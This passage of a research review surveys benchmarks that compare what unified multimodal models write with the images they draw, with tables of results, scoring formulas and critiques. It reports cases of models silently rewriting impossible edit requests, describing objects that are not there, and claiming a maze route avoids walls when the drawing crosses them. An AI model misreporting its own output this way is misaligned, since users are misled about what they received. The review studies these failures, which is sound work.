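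Jiang and colleagues ran no commercial models because they couldn't inspect how those models work. Hong and Zhou (2026) tested several in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, and the collapse largely disappeared. They asked image generators to write out full step-by-step solutions as pictures of a page. On 500 competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 reached the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-5.2 writing ordinary text. On school science questions, the scores were closer, at 97% and 99%.

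One comparison in this study bears directly on the VGUBench conclusion. The older GPT-Image-1.5 lets the user choose an image quality, and it solved 1% of the mathematics problems at the low setting and 52% at the medium setting. The model and the problems were the same, so image quality accounted for most of the difference in this case. The setting may change more than sharpness, but the result is a reason for caution about ruling out rendering as an explanation.

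Hong and Zhou compare an image generator with a separate language model, so the gap between 73% and 93% isn't strictly a gap inside one system. Some image services also rewrite prompts before drawing, so a language model may have solved the problem in text before the image model began.

The written steps were often worse than the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gave the right answer to 98% of the science questions, but the grader accepted only 32% of its reasoning steps. In mathematics the figures were 76% and 42%. Some of the faulty steps were probably sound ones that the image garbled, but Hong and Zhou also found many that were legible and wrong. A pupil who copied such a page would learn a bad method even though the answer was correct.

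Writing words on a black background is a peculiar use of an image generator. A more natural test is to ask for the answer itself as a picture, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, did. Their benchmark, GapEval, has 646 questions that a model can answer either way. It might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* or produce a photo of him. Or it sees three ducks and two other birds, and has to swap the numbers, either in a sentence or in a new picture. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1:

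| Type of question | Right in text (%) | Right as an image (%) | Right in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 95.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Counting and swapping | 25.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Following editing instructions | 95.7 | 90.4 | 86.2 |
| Reasoning | 73.0 | 56.1 | 51.0 |

On world knowledge, GPT-Image-1 could put into words nearly everything it could draw, but it often couldn't draw what it could put into words. The film posters gave the opposite result, so neither text nor images always convey more of what a model knows. Even within GapEval, BAGEL did better in text on world knowledge (88%, against 59% in images) but better in images at following editing instructions (76%, against 59% in text).

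Some correct images may also have been lucky. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image answered 61% of the reasoning questions correctly in text and 31% as images, but only 13% in both forms. The overlap would be expected to be about 19% even if success in one form were unrelated to success in the other.

GapEval's main measure is a Gap Score from 0 to 100, calculated with a statistical method that exam designers use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The score can be high even when a model's accuracy is similar in text and images. Emu3.5 got 3% of the counting questions right in text and none as images, yet its Gap Score for them is 93. The score evidently rises when a model fails in both forms, as well as when its results differ between them. The share of questions that a model gets right in both forms is a simpler measure.

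The GapEval researchers also trained several models on new or changed facts, either only in text or only in images. The training often did not carry over to the other modality, where outdated facts tended to persist. This agrees with the results from the invented faces and the earlier editing study.

### Scoring agreement one fact at a time

The experiments above score a model's words and pictures separately. Wang and colleagues, whose distinction between consistency and accuracy appears in the first section, instead compare the two fact by fact. Their benchmark, XTC-Bench, covers 2,000 photographs and more than 31,000 facts.

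The facts come from a *scene graph*, a diagram that lists the objects in a picture, the attributes of each object, and the relations between them. For a photo of a red cup on a wooden table, the graph has two objects, "cup" and "table". The cup has the attribute "red", the table has the attribute "wooden", and an arrow marked "on" runs from the cup to the table. Each of these entries is an atomic fact. The test then runs as follows:

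1. Software extracts a scene graph from a photograph and turns it into a written prompt.
2. The model under test draws a picture from the prompt.
3. The same software extracts a graph from the drawing, and a language model scores how well it matches each original fact.
4. The model under test looks at the original photograph and answers a question about each fact, such as "What colour is the cup?" The language model scores these answers too.

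Every fact *f* thus has a drawing score *g* and an understanding score *u*, both between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues call their measure of agreement *Continuous Cross-Task Agreement*, or CCTA. With *N* facts of equal weight,

CCTA = (1/N) Σ (1 − |g_f − u_f|)

A fact adds most to the total when its two scores are equal, even if both are zero. A model can therefore earn a high CCTA through consistent errors. The accuracy-weighted version multiplies each term by the average of the two scores, so that shared failures earn nothing:

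AW-CCTA = (1/N) Σ (1 − |g_f − u_f|) · (g_f + u_f)/2

With the cup photo, the model draws the cup red and recognises that it is red. It draws a metal table but recognises that the table in the photo is wooden. It gets the cup's position wrong both when drawing and when recognising.

| Fact | Drawn | Understood | Adds to CCTA | Adds to AW-CCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
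| The table is wooden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The cup is on the table | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest scores, with a CCTA of 0.706 and an accuracy-weighted score of 0.623. The open model MMaDA came third on CCTA with 0.630, but its accuracy-weighted score was only 0.144. MMaDA is poor at both drawing and answering, so in many of the cases where its answer and its image agree, both are wrong.

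A good part of a CCTA of 0.7 would arise by chance. Gemini's average scores were 0.795 for drawing and 0.740 for understanding. If every fact were marked either right or wrong, and errors in drawing were independent of errors in understanding, the two would agree on 0.795 × 0.740 + 0.205 × 0.260, or about 0.64 of the facts. For MMaDA the same calculation gives 0.56. Both models' CCTAs exceed these baselines by less than 0.08, and allowing for partial marks would raise the baselines further. This rough estimate suggests that a model's understanding of a fact in a photo is a weak predictor of whether it will draw that fact correctly.

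Wang and colleagues also had five computer science students judge a sample of results. The students rated how consistent each pair of outputs was and, separately, how reliable it was, meaning whether both outputs were correct. The plain CCTA had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the consistency ratings but only 0.39 with the reliability ratings. The accuracy-weighted version had correlations of 0.57 with consistency and 0.86 with reliability. Neither formula tracks both ratings closely, and a researcher who reports only the plain one risks praising a model that is consistently wrong.

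In XTC-Bench, the model answers questions about the original photograph, not about the picture it drew. Suppose the prompt specifies a red cup and the model draws a blue one, then looks at the photo and correctly answers "red". XTC-Bench records a disagreement, even though the model has said nothing false about either picture and might well have answered "blue" if shown its drawing. A low CCTA means that the model gets different things wrong when it draws than when it looks, and a user could encounter this without ever reading a false sentence.

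*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar setup but gives no credit for shared mistakes. A model answers questions about a supplied image, then draws a new image from the caption, and a separate judge model answers the same questions about the drawing. If the correct number of people is five but the model answers six and draws six, Liu and colleagues call this "spurious consistency" and score it zero, whereas the plain CCTA would give it full marks.

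On this measure Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.9%, GPT-5.2 84.7% and BAGEL 80.3%. These scores are much higher than those on XTC-Bench, partly because XTC-Bench's photographs contain on average eight to ten objects and a dozen or more relations. Under the strict rule, the score is also in effect the share of questions a model gets right both ways. Gemini 3 Pro was right about 98.3% of the supplied images and 88.1% of its drawings. If those two abilities were unrelated, it would be right both ways 86.6% of the time, so its consistency score adds almost nothing to the two accuracies. Excluding consistent errors makes sense if the aim is to find good models, but it makes the score less informative about whether a model is consistent.

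### Designs that show a model its own picture

To check a claim that accompanies its output, a model has to look at that output, and two designs include this step. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Self-Generative-Understanding. The model sees a photograph and writes a description of it. In a fresh session, it draws a picture from the description alone. In another fresh session, with only that picture carried over, it looks at the picture and answers a question about the original photograph.

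All six open models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse this way than when given the photograph. OmniGen2's average score across four sets of questions dropped the least, from 70% to 53%, while UniWorld-V1's fell from 74% to 44%. Scores fell especially far on questions about text in images, such as the title on a book cover. UniWorld-V1 fell from 81% to 29% on those questions.

Some of the information is lost before the model draws anything. On the questions about text, OmniGen2 answered 79% correctly from the photo, 60% from its own written description, and 57% from the picture it drew from that description. The model doesn't know the question when it writes the description, so it may mention the title of a book and leave out the author. For most of these models, though, drawing was a larger obstacle than describing. When the researchers used a stronger model for the describing step,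 scores on these questions changed by about three points at most, sometimes downward. Using the image generator Qwen-Image for the drawing step raised them by 12 to 39 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in reading its own pictures, perhaps because it leaves cues that only it can pick up. They paired models of similar ability and had each answer questions about the other's pictures. Janus-Pro answered 67% of questions correctly from its own pictures, and OmniGen2 answered 73% correctly from the same pictures. Of the other five models, three did slightly better on their own pictures than the outside model did, and two did slightly worse. These differences are too small and irregular to suggest that a model has privileged access to what it has drawn, which matters when choosing between a self-check and an independent checker.

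The marking scheme limits what this protocol can show about honesty, because the score measures how much of the photo's content remains after conversion to words and back to a picture. Suppose the photo shows five people, the model draws four, and it then looks at its drawing and answers "four". That is true of the drawing, but Zhang and colleagues mark it wrong because the photo shows five. If the model miscounts its drawing and answers "five", it gets the mark.

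Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Telephone Game*, let the trip go on for longer. Their test takes its name from the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. A model draws a picture from a caption, writes a new caption for the picture, draws again from the new caption, and so on. The chain can also start from a photo. At each step *k*, software turns the starting point and the latest output into lists of numbers that capture their meaning, and calculates how similar they are. Averaging the similarity S(k) over all *G* steps gives the *mean cumulative drift*:

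MCD = (1/G) Σ S(k)

Despite the name, a higher figure means less drift. If the similarities over three steps are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the MCD is 0.6.

Mollah and colleagues ran seven systems on 400 pairs of images and captions. BAGEL preserved meaning best. In chains that began with a caption, its later captions had a similarity of about 0.65 to the first, while those of VILA-U, another unified model, fell below 0.40. Four clocks became many, a brown bus became yellow, and a baseball bat became a spoon. A second measure, which checks counts, colours and positions after each round with object-detection software, also ranked BAGEL first and VILA-U last. A pipeline of two separate models did well on that measure but poorly on MCD, so it could apparently keep drawing the named objects while losing the rest of the scene.

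Drift can occur without any false statement. If a picture shows four clocks, the caption "clocks on a wall" is true but omits the number. A picture of twenty clocks also matches that caption, and the next caption can truthfully report twenty. In other cases, such as the bat, Mollah and colleagues say the model drew an object so badly that it failed to recognise it in the following step. A caption in those cases may well be false of the picture it accompanies. The researchers' similarity scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

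They also asked people to rate single steps without knowing which model produced them. Most models were better at describing a given image than at drawing from a given caption. For BAGEL, 10% of the samples combined a good description with a poor drawing, and none showed the reverse. This is mildly encouraging for self-checks because it suggests that the better models can often recognize what they cannot draw. But the images described in this part of the study were ordinary photographs, and a model's own failed drawings may be harder to interpret.

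### From disagreement to dishonesty

None of these experiments compares what a model writes about its own picture with what that picture shows.

| Design | What the model writes about | Can it see its own picture? | What the researchers compare the words with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal Aphasia | A poster or face it has learned | No | The real poster or face |
| VGUBench and GapEval | A question | No | The correct answer |
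| XTC-Bench | A photograph | No | Facts from the photograph |
| Unison | A supplied image | No | Facts from that image, and the model's drawing |
| Self-Generative-Understanding | Its own picture | Yes | The correct answer for the original photograph |
| The Telephone Game | Its own picture | Yes | The caption or photograph at the start of the chain |

Words and pictures diverged in both open and commercial models, for remembered posters and for newly learned facts. Sometimes the words were more accurate, and sometimes the picture was. A system that describes its picture from the request or from memory, without looking at it, is therefore relying on a poor source, even if a single network produced both. This strengthens the case for the norm against making claims about unseen images. The experiments don't show how often models make false claims, because no model was replying to a user. A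 model that failed to draw a wooden table might have sent the picture with a reply that never mentioned the table.

These experiments can't show whether any of the models was dishonest, because they don't separate what a model believes from what it can do. A model may miss a fact in a drawing because it draws badly, and may miss it in words because it reads images poorly or never learned the words. The experiments also gave the models no reason to deceive. To check for dishonesty, a researcher could stop the Telephone Game after one picture and apply the test from the previous section, comparing the sentence the system would send to a user with its answer to a neutral question while the picture is in view.

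## Experiments that compare a model's written reasoning with the image it draws

Some unified multimodal models write out their reasoning before they draw, so researchers can compare the plan with the picture that should match it in the same answer. If the plan is right and the picture contradicts it, the model worked out what to draw and then failed to draw it. The plan isn't an accompanying claim, though, because it comes before the picture and some products hide it from users.

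### Right reasoning, wrong picture

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, tested eight open unified models on prompts that only imply what the picture should show. In one, a table holds three green apples, and someone moves two into a bowl and then puts one back. The picture should show two apples on the table and one in the bowl. The benchmark has 2,000 such prompts, covering arithmetic, program code, spatial layout, changes to objects and short pieces of lettering. Each model draws in three settings:

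1. **Direct.** The model draws straight from the prompt.
2. **Reasoning-guided.** The model writes its reasoning, ends it with a refined prompt describing the final picture, and draws with all this text in view.
3. **De-contextualized.** The model draws from the refined prompt alone, without the original prompt or the rest of its reasoning.

A multimodal judge then checks each picture against a fixed criterion, such as the number of apples in each place. These are the results for five of the models on a subset of 500 prompts:

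| Model | Direct (% correct) | With reasoning in view (% correct) | From the refined prompt alone (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 6.6 | 17.8 | 62.6 |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2 | 23.4 | 62.0 |
| ThinkMorph | 5.4 | 15.4 | 51.4 |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 24.2 |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 |

Reasoning helped all eight models, but removing most of it before the model drew helped much more.

On deliberately difficult prompts, BAGEL's reasoning reached the right result 93.4% of the time, but only 17.8% of its pictures were right. Even if every correct picture followed correct reasoning, 75.6% of its answers combined correct reasoning with a picture that contradicted it.

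In one case, a customer drinks a brown iced coffee and leaves only the ice. BAGEL's refined prompt describes the cup as "empty except for the ice", but its image shows the cup full of brown liquid. In the apple example, BAGEL's reasoning gave the correct numbers, but its image shows three apples on the table and one in the bowl. In another case, its plan included an emergency box labelled "FIRE", but the box in the image is labelled "EIME".

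Poor drawing skill explains only part of this. BAGEL got 86% of the lettering prompts right when it drew from the refined prompt alone, but only 11% when its reasoning was also in context. When the researchers supplied refined prompts that people had checked, its overall score rose from 62.6% to 69.6%. The remaining 30% or so is a fair estimate of what BAGEL couldn't draw even from a correct description.

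Yang and colleagues suspect that models sometimes draw things because the reasoning mentions them. The reasoning about the cup mentions "brown iced coffee" in describing how the cup first looked. In another case, BAGEL's reasoning ended with the conclusion that a taco should have no sour cream, but its image included some. Maps of how much weight the model gave each word while drawing linked the word "cream" to the patch of cream. These maps show an association but can't establish that the word caused the cream to appear.

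A more convincing test kept BAGEL's refined prompt fixed and changed only the text before it. Accuracy was 62.6% with no added text, 21.0% with BAGEL's own reasoning, and 16.4% with reasoning about an unrelated prompt. Length can't explain much of the drop, since repeating the refined prompt eight times lowered accuracy by only six points. The reasoning also doesn't have to mention an earlier state of the same scene to do harm, and almost any additional content seems to distract the model.

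A unified model that draws from a finished prompt alone works much like a pipeline system. Sharing one context between words and pictures made the two disagree more often here, even though it is supposed to be an advantage of unified models. Yang and colleagues could not test whether commercial systems have the same problem. Google's Nano Banana Pro, for instance, doesn't show its full reasoning, and it may already discard that reasoning before it draws.

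### Requests that cannot be carried out

Sometimes a model should draw nothing because the requested edit is impossible. Shi and colleagues, whose blocked maze appears in the first section, built a benchmark called Draw-or-Decline from 1,050 pairs of image-editing requests, each with one possible request and one impossible one. The pairs are split evenly into seven categories of 150, six showing everyday scenes and one showing mazes.

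In the everyday scenes, both requests concern the same image. One might ask for a matte black coating on a car's body, and the other for a coating on its rear spoiler, even though the car has no spoiler. Adding a spoiler first would break the rule that an edit must leave the rest of the image unchanged. In the mazes, the instruction stays the same, but the researchers turn one cell of the only path into a wall. A model therefore has to look at the maze to know whether it can be solved.

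The benchmark has two main measures. *Editing success*, E, is the share of possible requests for which the model makes the change and leaves everything else as it was. *Refusal success*, D, is the share of impossible requests that the model declines in both text and image. If *N* is the number of impossible requests,

D = (1/N) Σ 1[the text states that the edit is impossible, and no image follows]

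where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A model that always draws scores zero on D, and one that always declines scores zero on E.

The researchers relaxed the second condition because some interfaces always produce an image. They gave credit for a refusal in the text even if a picture followed. A reply that contains both a statement that an edit is impossible and the edited picture therefore counts as a success, even though its text and image don't match.

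Even with this leniency, none of the eight models refused more than 1.7% of the impossible requests. UniREdit-BAGEL, a version of BAGEL with extra training in editing, was the strongest editor. It succeeded on 68.4% of the possible edits and refused 0.4% of the impossible ones. It solved about half of the open mazes but refused none of the blocked ones.

To find out why, the researchers read five models' reasoning on every impossible request and sorted the responses into four patterns. Their example of an impossible request is to dry out "the third pond from the left" in an image with only one pond.

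| Pattern | What the model writes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | There is no third pond, so the edit can't be done. | Nothing |
| Acknowledge then comply | There is no third pond, but the model plans the edit anyway, often by adding ponds. | Mismatch, if the picture shows the pond that the text called missing |
| Premise rewriting | The model plans to dry the only pond and doesn't mention the change. | Silent change of task |
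| Premise acceptance | The model describes three ponds, or plans the edit without checking the image. | False description of the user's image, or an unchecked assumption |

A model can silently change the task without writing anything false. "The pond will look dry" is true of a picture with one dry pond, so a checker that compares only the text and the picture would pass it. To detect the change, the checker also needs the user's request. Such a checker can also miss a false description of the original picture. If the model wrongly writes that the original has three ponds and then draws three, the text and the new picture match because both contain the same error.

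For each of the five models, at least 96.8% of responses followed one of the last two patterns in the table, so the model went ahead without saying that the edit couldn't be done. The models differed in how they did this. BAGEL didn't check the image in 57.5% of its responses, UniREdit-BAGEL described things that weren't there in 50.2%, and SenseNova-U1.0 silently dropped the impossible part of the request in 48.1%.

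One request was to tip over "the second wine glass from the right" in a picture with a single glass. UniREdit-BAGEL wrote that there was only one glass, then wrote a plan to show a second one lying on its side. Uni-CoT's plan was to tip the only glass. BAGEL's plan described the spill as if the second glass existed.

No model openly recognised the problem and then drew anyway in more than 2.9% of its responses. A model that writes that a wall blocks the maze and then draws through the wall is therefore a striking but rare case. The researchers sorted the responses by their text alone, so these percentages don't show how often the pictures matched the plans.

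### Reminders, separate readers and training

A model that never mentions the missing pond may not have detected that it was missing, or may have had that information and not used it. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to every request that told the model to report if no solution existed. The added sentence resembles the neutral question in a test of honesty, but it also hints that refusing is acceptable.

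| Model | Impossible requests refused, no reminder (%) | Impossible requests refused, with reminder (%) | Possible requests refused, with reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| SenseNova-U1.0 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 5.2 |
| BAGEL | 0.0 | 55.0 | 28.9 |
| ThinkMorph | 1.7 | 57.5 | 35.6 |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 0.0 | 16.0 | 21.3 |

With the reminder, BAGEL refused impossible requests about twice as often as possible ones. It could evidently tell them apart to some extent, but did not use that ability without the reminder. It also refused more than a quarter of the possible requests, so it would be a stretch to say that it could reliably identify impossible edits all along. BAGEL-Canvas refused possible requests more often than impossible ones. For most of these models, inability seems a better explanation than concealment.

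Pipeline systems were better at identifying impossible requests. In these systems, a separate vision-language model, which reads images and text but doesn't draw, read the request and wrote an instruction for an image editor. Without the reminder, the largest of the four vision-language models tested wrote that the edit was impossible for 38.6% of the impossible requests. But it had no way to stop the process, so it wrote an instruction anyway and the editor drew the picture. In these cases, the mismatch came from how the engineers had connected the two models.

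With the reminder and a way to stop, the same reader refused 83.6% of the impossible requests. It also refused 27.8% of the possible ones, and the system's editing success fell to 48.9%.

Training worked better than either approach. Shi and colleagues' method, VisTA, uses 38,224 pairs of possible and impossible requests to train a model to reason first and then either draw or end its answer with a written marker that it is declining. After this training, UniREdit-BAGEL refused, without any reminder, 93.0% of impossible requests and only 0.8% of possible ones. Its editing success rose from 68.4% to 74.3%.

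Most of that rise probably came from further practice at editing, since a control model trained only on the possible requests reached 72.0%. The control refused only 0.3% of impossible requests, so the model learned to refuse from the impossible examples. The reasoning in those examples also mattered. When the researchers replaced it with stock refusals, the model refused 41.3% of blocked mazes, down from 96.0%.

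The training pairs come from the same seven categories as the test, and the same two language models wrote the impossible everyday requests for both, although the researchers excluded any training image or maze that appeared in the test. The 93.0% therefore shows how well the model handles more requests of the kinds it was trained on.

To test whether a model would refuse impossible requests of a kind missing from its training, they trained one model without mazes and another without requests about motion. The first refused 94.0% of blocked mazes, and the second refused 90.7% of impossible motion requests. The maze result is more impressive because a maze looks nothing like the everyday scenes in the remaining training data. The model trained without mazes solved only 48.0% of the open mazes, compared with 88.0% after full training, so it had learned to decline impossible mazes without getting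 better at solving possible ones.

Shi and colleagues don't report how many open mazes this model refused, so some of its success may reflect a general caution about mazes. It still solved nearly as many as UniREdit-BAGEL had (51.3%), which suggests that any such caution had little effect on how many it solved. These results don't show whether this kind of training also makes a model more honest in other situations.

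### Text that follows a picture

In *interleaved reasoning*, a model writes a step, draws a picture, looks at the picture and writes the next step. The text after a drawing is the closest thing in these experiments to an accompanying claim, because it describes a picture the model can see.

*Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model's text and image disagree twice. The model plans a route through a maze, then draws a different route that passes through walls. After looking at the drawing, it writes that the path reaches the end "without hitting any walls" and concludes that it has solved the maze. Li and colleagues call this *modal isolation*, meaning that the model alternates between words and pictures without using either to inform the other.

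They describe each step with three versions of the scene: the one the text intends (ŵ), the one the picture shows (w), and the one the next piece of text reads from the picture (w̃). If *d* measures how far apart two versions are, the loss over all the steps is

L = Σ [α · d(ŵ, w) + β · d(w, w̃)]

where α and β set how much each kind of error counts. Suppose a model plans to draw five people and draws four, *d* is the difference in number, and both weights are 1. If the next sentence reports four people, the loss is 1 + 0 = 1. If it reports five, the loss is 1 + 1 = 2. The second sentence agrees perfectly with the plan, so a researcher who compared only the two pieces of text would find nothing wrong.

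Li and colleagues used the idea to train BAGEL on four kinds of visual puzzle. First they replaced some pictures in worked solutions with wrong ones and taught the model to point out the error. Then they rewarded it for pictures that matched its drawing instructions. By the judge model's scores, the second stage raised the average fidelity of pictures to text from 64.7% to 70.9%. The fidelity of text to pictures slipped from 65.5% to 64.5%, so the text still failed to reflect the picture properly in about a third of cases.

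Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 25.4% to 71.0%, which Li and colleagues credit to better agreement between words and pictures. But their baseline is the original BAGEL, which had no special training on these puzzles, while the trained models were trained on about 7,000 to 8,000 worked solutions of each kind. Telling how much of the gain came from agreement and how much from training on the puzzles would require a model trained on the same solutions with the correct pictures left in. The second stage, which is easier to interpret, added only about four points.

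### Whether the stated step drove the answer

A model's picture and text can agree even if neither influenced the other. A model might draw the correct path through a maze, describe it correctly, and still take its answer entirely from a plan it wrote earlier. Researchers call a stated step *causally faithful* if it helped produce the answer.

A model's text and pictures can also disagree even when one influences the other. *UReason*, for example, showed that BAGEL's reasoning strongly affected its pictures, mostly by making them worse. The rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence of whether a model used its pictures.

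The usual way to test for causal faithfulness is to corrupt a step and see whether the answer changes. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, did this with models that zoom in on parts of a photograph while answering a question about it. In one condition they introduced mistakes into the written reasoning and left the zoomed-in crops alone. In the other they kept the text and replaced the crops with crops of the wrong region. The effect of each change is the resulting difference in accuracy:

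Visual effect = accuracy with wrong crops − accuracy with original crops

Textual effect = accuracy with corrupted text − accuracy with original text

On a test of finding small details in large photographs, the textual effect was −13.1 percentage points for the model DeepEyes and −8.2 for another model, Pixel-Reasoner. The visual effects were −1.1 and −1.6 points, respectively, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

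The crops were often of little use. A separate model, working from the crops alone, answered the questions successfully 59% of the time with DeepEyes's crops and 41% with Pixel-Reasoner's. Liu and colleagues blame training that rewards a model for zooming in, whether or not it zooms in on the right place.

The small visual effects don't prove that the models ignored what they saw. Each model still had the whole photograph and could have found the answer there after receiving a wrong crop. In longer chains, text written after the original crop may also have described it. The result may not carry over to pictures that a model draws itself, because the crops came from real photographs.

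Liu and colleagues then trained a model with a reward for crops that were small but sufficient to answer the question. A separate model could now answer 76% of the questions from the crops alone, and the visual effect grew to −3.7 points. But across models and tests, greater faithfulness didn't consistently come with greater accuracy. A developer who selects models only for correct answers may therefore choose one whose visual steps have little effect on its answers.

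For pictures that models draw themselves, the nearest evidence comes from asking models the same questions with and without a drawing step. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,000 questions about images. Drawing first usually lowered accuracy, from 31.6% to 26.6% for Show-o2 and from 32.2% to 24.2% for Ovis-U1. BAGEL's overall accuracy barely changed (35.8% to 36.1%), but it rose from 2% to 28% on mazes and from 1% to 20% on sliding puzzles, where a drawing can keep track of positions. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) also found that the benefit depends on the task, and that two unified models improved on different tasks.

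Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o score, from 1 to 5, how well each drawing carried out the intended plan and how well the final answer fitted the drawing and the question. They conclude that good alignment is necessary for a drawing to help, but not sufficient. Their figures support the claim that it is not sufficient better than the claim that it is necessary. BAGEL's drawings followed the plan best on perception questions, where drawing lowered its accuracy by almost three points. Drawing raised its accuracy most, by almost eight points, on puzzles and games, where its answers fitted its drawings worst.

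One possible reason is that drawing first also changes the instructions and adds a step of computation, and either could affect the answer regardless of what the picture shows. Replacing the model's drawing with a wrong one, as Liu and colleagues did with crops, would test whether the drawing's content matters.

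## Benchmarks of illustrated documents and narrated videos

Text and image can disagree at any step of an illustrated recipe, and in a narrated video a correct picture can also appear too late. Benchmarks of these longer outputs come closer to testing claims that accompany images than most of the experiments above, because they score words presented together with pictures. But most of them score how well the words and pictures work together overall, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a statement was false.

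### Illustrated documents

*Holistic Evaluation for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterleavedBench, an early benchmark of 815 tasks, such as continuing a how-to article or writing an illustrated fairy tale. GPT-4o graded each output from 0 to 5 on five aspects, including the quality of the pictures and their coherence with the text. GILL, an early shallow-fusion model, scored 3.21 for picture quality but only 1.53 for coherence, partly because it often wrote no text. An output without text scores 0 for text quality, and any other output scores at least 1, so GILL's average of 0.75 means that at least a quarter of the outputs graded on text quality had no text.

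*Interleaved Scene Graphs for Text-and-Image Generation Evaluation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) breaks each of 1,150 requests into blocks of text and pictures and the relations required between them, such as "Text 1 describes Image 1". A multimodal judge answers a question about each relation and also grades the output as a whole. Pipeline systems scored 6.26 overall, and the best unified model scored 2.96. Pipeline systems also scored higher on InterleavedBench. Liu and colleagues point out that the language model in a pipeline writes image prompts that fit its own text.

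Newer benchmarks have kept the separate grade for agreement but define it in different ways. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A High Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation*, compared 13 systems on a benchmark of 4,000 questions that call for both text and pictures. Human experts and a specially trained judge model, SynJudge, scored the answers. These are the experts' average scores for six of the systems:

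| System | Image quality | Image-text synergy | Completeness of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 | 4.41 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 with FLUX | 4.43 | 3.81 | 3.94 |
| Emu3 | 3.87 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| BAGEL | 4.18 | 2.81 | 2.97 |
| Janus-Pro | 3.16 | 2.55 | 2.93 |
| D-DiT | 3.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BAGEL drew better pictures than Emu3 but scored lower on synergy, which measures how well the text and pictures work together. Synergy scores closely follow how complete the text is, so BAGEL's lower score doesn't show that it contradicted itself more often. D-DiT wrote almost nothing useful, so there was little text to compare with its pictures.

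The synergy score also penalises repetition. A picture of five people with the sentence "This picture shows five people" is consistent, but it loses points because the text only describes the picture. After Feng and colleagues trained BAGEL on 200,000 of their own examples, its synergy score from SynJudge rose from 2.87 to 4.02, while image quality barely changed. Text completeness rose by almost the same amount as synergy, so this gain, too, may have little to do with fewer contradictions.

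A measure called ILScore comes closer to measuring agreement in the ordinary sense. In *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define ILScore's "image-text accuracy" as coherence, relevance and logical consistency between text and pictures. They score each picture separately for content, clarity and appearance.

| Model | Image-text accuracy | Single-image accuracy |
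|---|---|---|
| Emu3.5 | 4.09 | 6.66 |
| ILLUME-X | 4.07 | 6.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.32 | 6.39 |

All three models scored lower for agreement between text and images than for the images themselves, but the criteria for agreement may simply be stricter, so comparing models on the same measure is safer. On questions that call for an answer with pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.76 for its images and Emu3.5 scored 5.75, but for agreement Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.00 and Emu3.5 scored 5.00. A buyer who chose between them on image quality would have picked the one whose text fitted its images worse. The same researchers created ILScore and ILLUME-X, so ILLUME-X's near tie with Emu3.5 deserves some caution.

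### Narrated explanations, one spoken unit at a time

*VisualTalk-Bench* tests videos in which an animated presenter answers a question in front of a chart or diagram. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualTalk-Bench*, gave six systems the same 100 requests. Twenty concern company reports, such as how a bank's deposits and loans have grown, and the rest are school topics in Chinese or English, such as the water cycle. The evaluation of agreement between speech and picture runs like this:

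1. The evaluator takes a short unit of the narration and notes when the presenter speaks it.
2. It looks at what is on screen during that time.
3. It judges whether the screen conveys the same information. The possible judgments are full agreement, partial agreement without a material contradiction, and disagreement or nothing relevant on screen.
4. It converts the judgments to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them, first within each scene and then across the scenes of an answer.

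If full agreement counts for 100 points, partial agreement for 50 and disagreement for 0, a scene with eight units in full agreement, one in partial agreement and one in disagreement would score 85.

The evaluator checks the facts separately. A language model extracts the factual claims from the speech and from the screen, and compares each one with reference material and general knowledge. A claim can be supported, a valid addition, incorrect or uncertain. For either speech or visuals, the *factual precision* is

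F = 100 × (supported + valid additions) / (supported + valid additions + incorrect)

Uncertain claims and omissions don't count toward the score, so a video that makes one true claim and ignores the rest of the question can score 100.

The reason for keeping facts and agreement apart is easiest to see with an invented bank whose loans grew by 8% and whose deposits grew by 5%:

| Narration | Chart on screen | Is the speech true? | Is the chart true? | Do they agree? |
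|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loans grew by 8%" | Loans up 8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Loans grew by 8%" | Deposits up 5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Loans grew by 8%" | Loans up 3% | Yes | No | No |
| "Loans grew by 3%" | Loans up 3% | No | No | Yes |

A fact-checker would pass the video that discusses loans over a chart of deposits, although a viewer could easily mistake 5% for the growth in loans. A check that only compares the text with the images would pass the error in the last row, because it appears in both.

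Each of the six systems pairs a language model, which plans the explanation, with a different video model. Zhang and colleagues themselves built the system that uses Avatar-O.

| Video model | Facts in speech | Facts in visuals | Agreement of speech and visuals | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
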